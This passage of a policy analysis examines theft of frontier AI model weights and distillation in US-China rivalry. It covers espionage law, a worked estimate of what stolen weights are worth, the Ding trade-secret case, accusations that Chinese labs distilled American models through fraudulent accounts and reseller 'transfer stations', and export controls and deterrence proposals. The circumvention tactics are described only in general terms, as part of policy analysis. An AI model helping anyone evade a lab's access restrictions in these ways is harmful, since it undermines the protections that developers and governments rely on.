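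This vagueness serves American interests, because a strict rule would restrict US intelligence agencies. A former head of the CIA and NSA called the 2015 theft of personnel records "honorable espionage work". But the vagueness also limits what the United States can lawfully do when it is the victim. International law lets a state respond to an illegal act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal. If the theft was not illegal, the victim can take only measures that are lawful anyway, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. Armed force is even harder to justify, because the UN Charter allows a state to use it in self-defence only against an armed attack.

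Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards treating any unauthorised access as a violation, partly because AI gives the leading powers more to protect. The Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced weights on national security grounds, though the government withdrew that restriction in May 2025. Kurosaki also distinguishes model weights, which are themselves a capability, from the personnel files, which contained information about American capabilities. This is one scholar's view, and Washington has not adopted the rule that any unauthorised access is a violation.

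The legal argument is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do, because they can secretly do things they could not defend in public. The legal ambiguity that leaves American weights unprotected also lets American spies break into Chinese labs without admitting that they have broken the law. A weak legal case therefore makes open military retaliation less likely but does much less to prevent covert sabotage.

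### What stolen weights are worth

If a stolen model brings little advantage, a government has little reason to fight over it. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives several reasons to doubt that the advantage would be large. A thief with few chips could not compete commercially with the lab that built the model, and the weights alone would teach it little about building a better one. If freely available models are only a couple of months behind the best one, stealing the best one adds little. The thief may also have only one chance, because a lab that discovers a theft will tighten its security.

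The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the thief has a tenth of the victim's chips and is six months behind, and the victim will finish a new frontier model in three months. Suppose also that the thief's own researchers keep up their usual pace.

On the day of the theft, the thief gets a model as good as the victim's best, but can run only about a tenth as many copies. After three months, the victim has a better model. After six months, the thief's researchers would have built a model as good as the stolen one anyway. The theft has therefore given the thief use of the model six months early, but the model matched the victim's best for only three of those months, and the thief's own research is still six months behind.

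Early use of a stolen model could still do great harm. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of weight security, is most concerned about thieves who use a model "to do something terrible". The lab having a better model a few months later would not prevent this. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he adds that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This is most plausible for a country that starts years behind. China is much closer to the frontier, so it would gain less time.

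The calculation changes if we assume instead that the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. Without the theft, the thief would have needed six months to build a model that gave the same speed-up. With the stolen model, it can do those six months of research at the faster pace. If research goes *s* times as fast, the thief gains extra progress equal to 6 × (*s* − 1) months of research at the old pace.

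| Research pace with the stolen model | Progress in the first six months | Lasting gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | None |
| 1.5 times as fast | 9 months | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months |
| Five times as fast | 30 months | 24 months |

This gain doesn't disappear when the victim releases a better model, because it has gone into the thief's own research. If each new model speeds up research further, the gain will keep growing.

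Banerjee uses the fivefold figure to describe a hypothetical model worth stealing. METR estimated about twofold for Anthropic. A thief with a tenth of the chips would probably see a smaller effect, because it would need chips both to run the model and to test new ideas.

Even a large speed-up would not by itself put the thief ahead, because the victim has the same model and more chips. Suppose the victim starts with a lead equal to six months of progress at the old pace, and the model lets any state that has it work five times as fast. After half a year, the lead would have grown to thirty months without the theft, but would still be six months with it. The victim would lose a chance to pull far ahead, and if it paused, the thief could close the gap in about five weeks.

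The argument that states will treat model theft as ordinary spying is strong for models that are merely useful, but much weaker for models that greatly speed up research. After a theft, leaders would have to guess which kind had been stolen.

### Whether spying could calm rivals

Spying might even reduce the risk of war. If countries can usually steal each other's advances, none can expect a monopoly on the most powerful AI, so each has less reason to attack a rival to prevent one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. They are more worried about the race itself, and point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Spying can therefore reassure a government only if its leaders trust their spies to succeed.

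Spying can also reassure a government by showing it what its rival has. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries may each overestimate their own strength and both expect to win a war. A spy who reads a lab's test results can correct this mistake without copying the weights.

The history of the atomic bomb only partly supports this argument. Soviet spying helped shorten the American monopoly, and the two countries never fought a direct war. But the prospect of losing their superiority led some Americans to call for an attack while they still had it.

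Very strong lab security would remove some of this reassurance. If a lab reached RAND's SL5, a rival could neither copy its models nor easily find out how good they were. A government that had counted on catching up through theft might start to fear a monopoly and consider sabotage, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. The period before the lab became secure could be especially tense, because the rival would have a reason to steal what it could before losing access.

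But poor security is a bad way to keep the peace. Spies may fail, and a country with a tenth of its rival's chips cannot become an equal by stealing a model. Poor security would also let in criminals and saboteurs. A government could protect the weights and still show rivals roughly how capable its models are, for instance by publishing test results or allowing inspections. This would make rivals less likely to misjudge its strength, but it would not assure them that they could catch up. To ease a rival's fear of falling behind, the leading country would have to share some of the technology or persuade the rival that it would not use its lead to make threats.

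## How Washington and Beijing have responded so far

Neither government has publicly responded to an AI theft with sabotage or force. Washington began by prosecuting an engineer and has since moved on to sanctions and tighter controls on computing power. Beijing has mostly protested. It took trade countermeasures in June 2026, but in response to a different complaint.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential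 investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. But in August trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that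 Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

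On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names all five. The sanctions freeze any property the five have under US jurisdiction and forbid almost all transactions with them except importing goods, according to the official listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The government first used this law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

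In imposing these sanctions, the State Department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft of trade secrets. That accusation did not depend on a link to the Chinese state, so Washington could punish the companies even though a judge had found such a link unproven two months earlier. The sanctions came more than four years after Ding's first uploads.

### The distillation dispute

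Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, has caused a much larger quarrel. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for only a small share. It used Claude partly to grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades.

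The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models. Blocking accounts had limited effect. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with unrelated ones, and new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

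Washington was slow to punish the companies. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. But the Trump administration held off on listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

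The dispute grew sharper in July, after Moonshot released a strong coding model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that did this on an industrial scale. Moonshot replied that the model's performance came from original changes to its architecture, but a lab can invent a new architecture and still train it on another model's outputs. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026).

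In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, widened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They described a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models and hide where requests come from. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

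The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about a practice without having ordered it, and "likely" means that the agencies were not certain Beijing even knew. Washington would need to show considerably more to hold the Chinese state responsible.

Some of the advisory's dates also don't fit. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late September 2025), which all came out too late to help train the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under both names, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after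 the period they give. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

The companies may still have used distillation despite these mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had separately reported finding it on their own services. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used in training R1. But the advisory is poor evidence of how much distillation contributed to R1, and careless lists make it easier for Beijing to dismiss the whole accusation.

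In October the US government, citing national security, ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The order takes customers away from Chinese companies but does not stop them from distilling US models.

### What Beijing threatened and what it did

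On 22 June 2026, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten US companies and barred Chinese government bodies from buying the products of 46 others. This was its clearest retaliation that year. China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) reported that it was a direct response to the Pentagon adding more companies to its list of businesses with alleged links to the Chinese military. The additions included Alibaba and Baidu, so the dispute involved AI companies, but the commerce ministry's stated complaint was about the list, not accusations of theft.

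Many of the American targets were defence contractors. An analyst quoted in PBS's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* expected the effect of the export controls to be "quite symbolic" because such companies do little business in China. A Chinese trade scholar told China Daily that Beijing had chosen narrow targets so that it could press Washington to reverse course without escalating.

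Beijing has been vaguer about theft itself. In July the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. It used similar words in October about the sanctions in the Ding case, but ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) noted that the ministry did not specify any measures. The ministry also denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

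Three days before those sanctions, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not offering access to them through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal seems intended more to protect China's own technology than to punish the United States for its accusations, and it suggests that Beijing also thinks it has models worth guarding.

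Chinese accusations of American hacking have so far played little part in the dispute. When DeepSeek reported large-scale attacks on its service in January 2025, the Chinese security firm QiAnXin told state media that the traffic came from US internet addresses. Hackers can route attacks through computers in other countries, so the addresses do not show that the US government was involved. In reported statements from July and October 2026, Chinese officials complained of suppression but did not accuse Washington of breaking into Chinese labs.

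### Export controls on chips and weights

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China mainly to preserve its lead in computing power. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, found that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent.

Washington has loosened some of the controls and tightened others since then. In January 2026 the Trump administration began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. On 19 November, a new rule imposed licensing requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. The rule closed off a way for these companies to use Nvidia chips without importing them, according to The Business Times' *US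 chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Later that month, in a move unrelated to distillation, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. Six were connected with the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and one was a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that the department did not state that any diversion had occurred.

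Weights have had much less legal protection. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except models whose weights anyone could download. In May, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the framework. The November 2026 measures concern chips and computing power, not weights.

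A licence requirement could not have done much to stop spies, who would not apply for a licence. It might have helped indirectly by limiting which foreign data centres could hold copies of the weights.

Chip controls make a stolen model less useful, since a thief needs chips to run it. But they also make it harder for Chinese labs to build a comparable model themselves, which gives them more reason to steal one. Just Security describes a long series of adaptations in which Chinese companies answered each restriction with stockpiling, smuggling, front companies or foreign data centres, and lists distillation as the latest.

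New controls increase a Chinese lab's incentive to steal a model if they slow the lab's own development by a larger factor than they reduce its capacity to run the stolen model. Suppose the lab would need six months to match the best American model, and the controls extend this to twelve. A stolen copy would then be useful for twelve months instead of six. If the controls also halve the number of copies the lab can run, the two effects cancel out and the incentive stays the same.

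Recent reports suggest that the slowdown could be large. The Business Times reports that people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says the U.S. government and American labs are clamping down at the same time. If both efforts work, copying weights will be one of the few shortcuts Chinese labs have left.

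It is harder to estimate how much chip controls limit the number of copies of a stolen model that a thief could run. A lab needs a large cluster of closely connected chips to train a frontier model, but it can run a finished one on smaller groups of chips in different places. This suggests that the controls hinder training more than use, and so increase the temptation to steal. An intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking might need only a modest number of copies, and chip controls could hardly stop it from running them. Tighter controls therefore make the labs' own security more important, though they still limit how far a thief could use stolen weights to speed up its own research.

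### Announcing penalties in advance

Several proposals aim to deter theft by making the penalty clear beforehand. Just Security's June 2026 plan would respond to distillation in three phases. Washington would ease the pressure if a company met certain conditions, such as promising, in a way outsiders can verify, to stop its campaigns and dismantle its fraudulent accounts.

| Phase | Proposed penalty | Nearest step Washington has taken |
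|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List | Held off listing DeepSeek |
| 2 | Stop US cloud companies from supplying listed labs with computing for training, and sanction the individuals and resellers involved | Restricted Chinese companies' use of US chips in overseas data centres |
| 3 | Freeze the labs' assets and threaten foreign companies that supply them | Froze the assets of Ding's company and its investors |

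The order of the phases is meant to keep some threats in reserve, since a government that began with the harshest sanctions would invite retaliation and have little left to threaten. Just Security also advises against using the 2022 trade-secrets law for distillation, because courts have not settled whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. This may explain why Washington used the law over Google's internal documents but not over Kimi K3. The plan is also open to the charge of hypocrisy, because American labs trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

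In his July warning, Bessent named the possible penalties but did not say how much distillation would trigger them or how a company could get them lifted. This vagueness leaves Washington free to decide each case, but a company that doesn't know how much distillation is too much may assume that it can continue. The June decision to spare DeepSeek probably made the warning less believable, because it showed that Washington would put off penalties to protect relations with Beijing.

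Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that rival governments would agree on, with steps up to physical attack. Just Security's plan is for Washington alone. It stops at sanctions and does not set a penalty for stealing model weights.

Weight theft would be harder to deter than distillation, at least some of which a lab can trace through its own customer accounts. A penalty deters theft only if the loss it imposes, multiplied by the chance that the thief will be identified and punished, exceeds the gain. If a skilled intelligence service had only a one in five chance of being caught and punished, the penalty would have to be more than five times the value of the stolen weights. Sanctions on a single company are unlikely to be that severe.

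Beijing can also threaten penalties. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily that the June countermeasures would form a "deterrence mechanism" and make Washington hesitate before imposing more sanctions. Just Security calls Chinese controls on critical minerals the most serious risk, because the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. A trade conflict could therefore become costly for both countries well before either considered sabotage.

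### The AI dialogue

The two governments have kept talking while adding restrictions. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the month the new rule on overseas computing took effect. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither side put this in a written statement.

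Theft does not appear in these public accounts of the talks. Beijing came closest to connecting the two in its October statement on the Ding sanctions and the ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies, in which the commerce ministry urged Washington to "make good use" of the dialogue. The ministry seems to want to use the talks to challenge American restrictions, while Washington would presumably want to discuss the conduct that led to them.

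The incident channel could be useful even if the two sides never agree about distillation. If an American lab found a suspected Chinese intruder, American officials could use the channel to ask for an explanation before deciding how to respond. Beijing would probably deny involvement, but it could also signal that it did not intend an attack. The governments' public announcements do not make clear whether a break-in at a lab would count as an AI incident.
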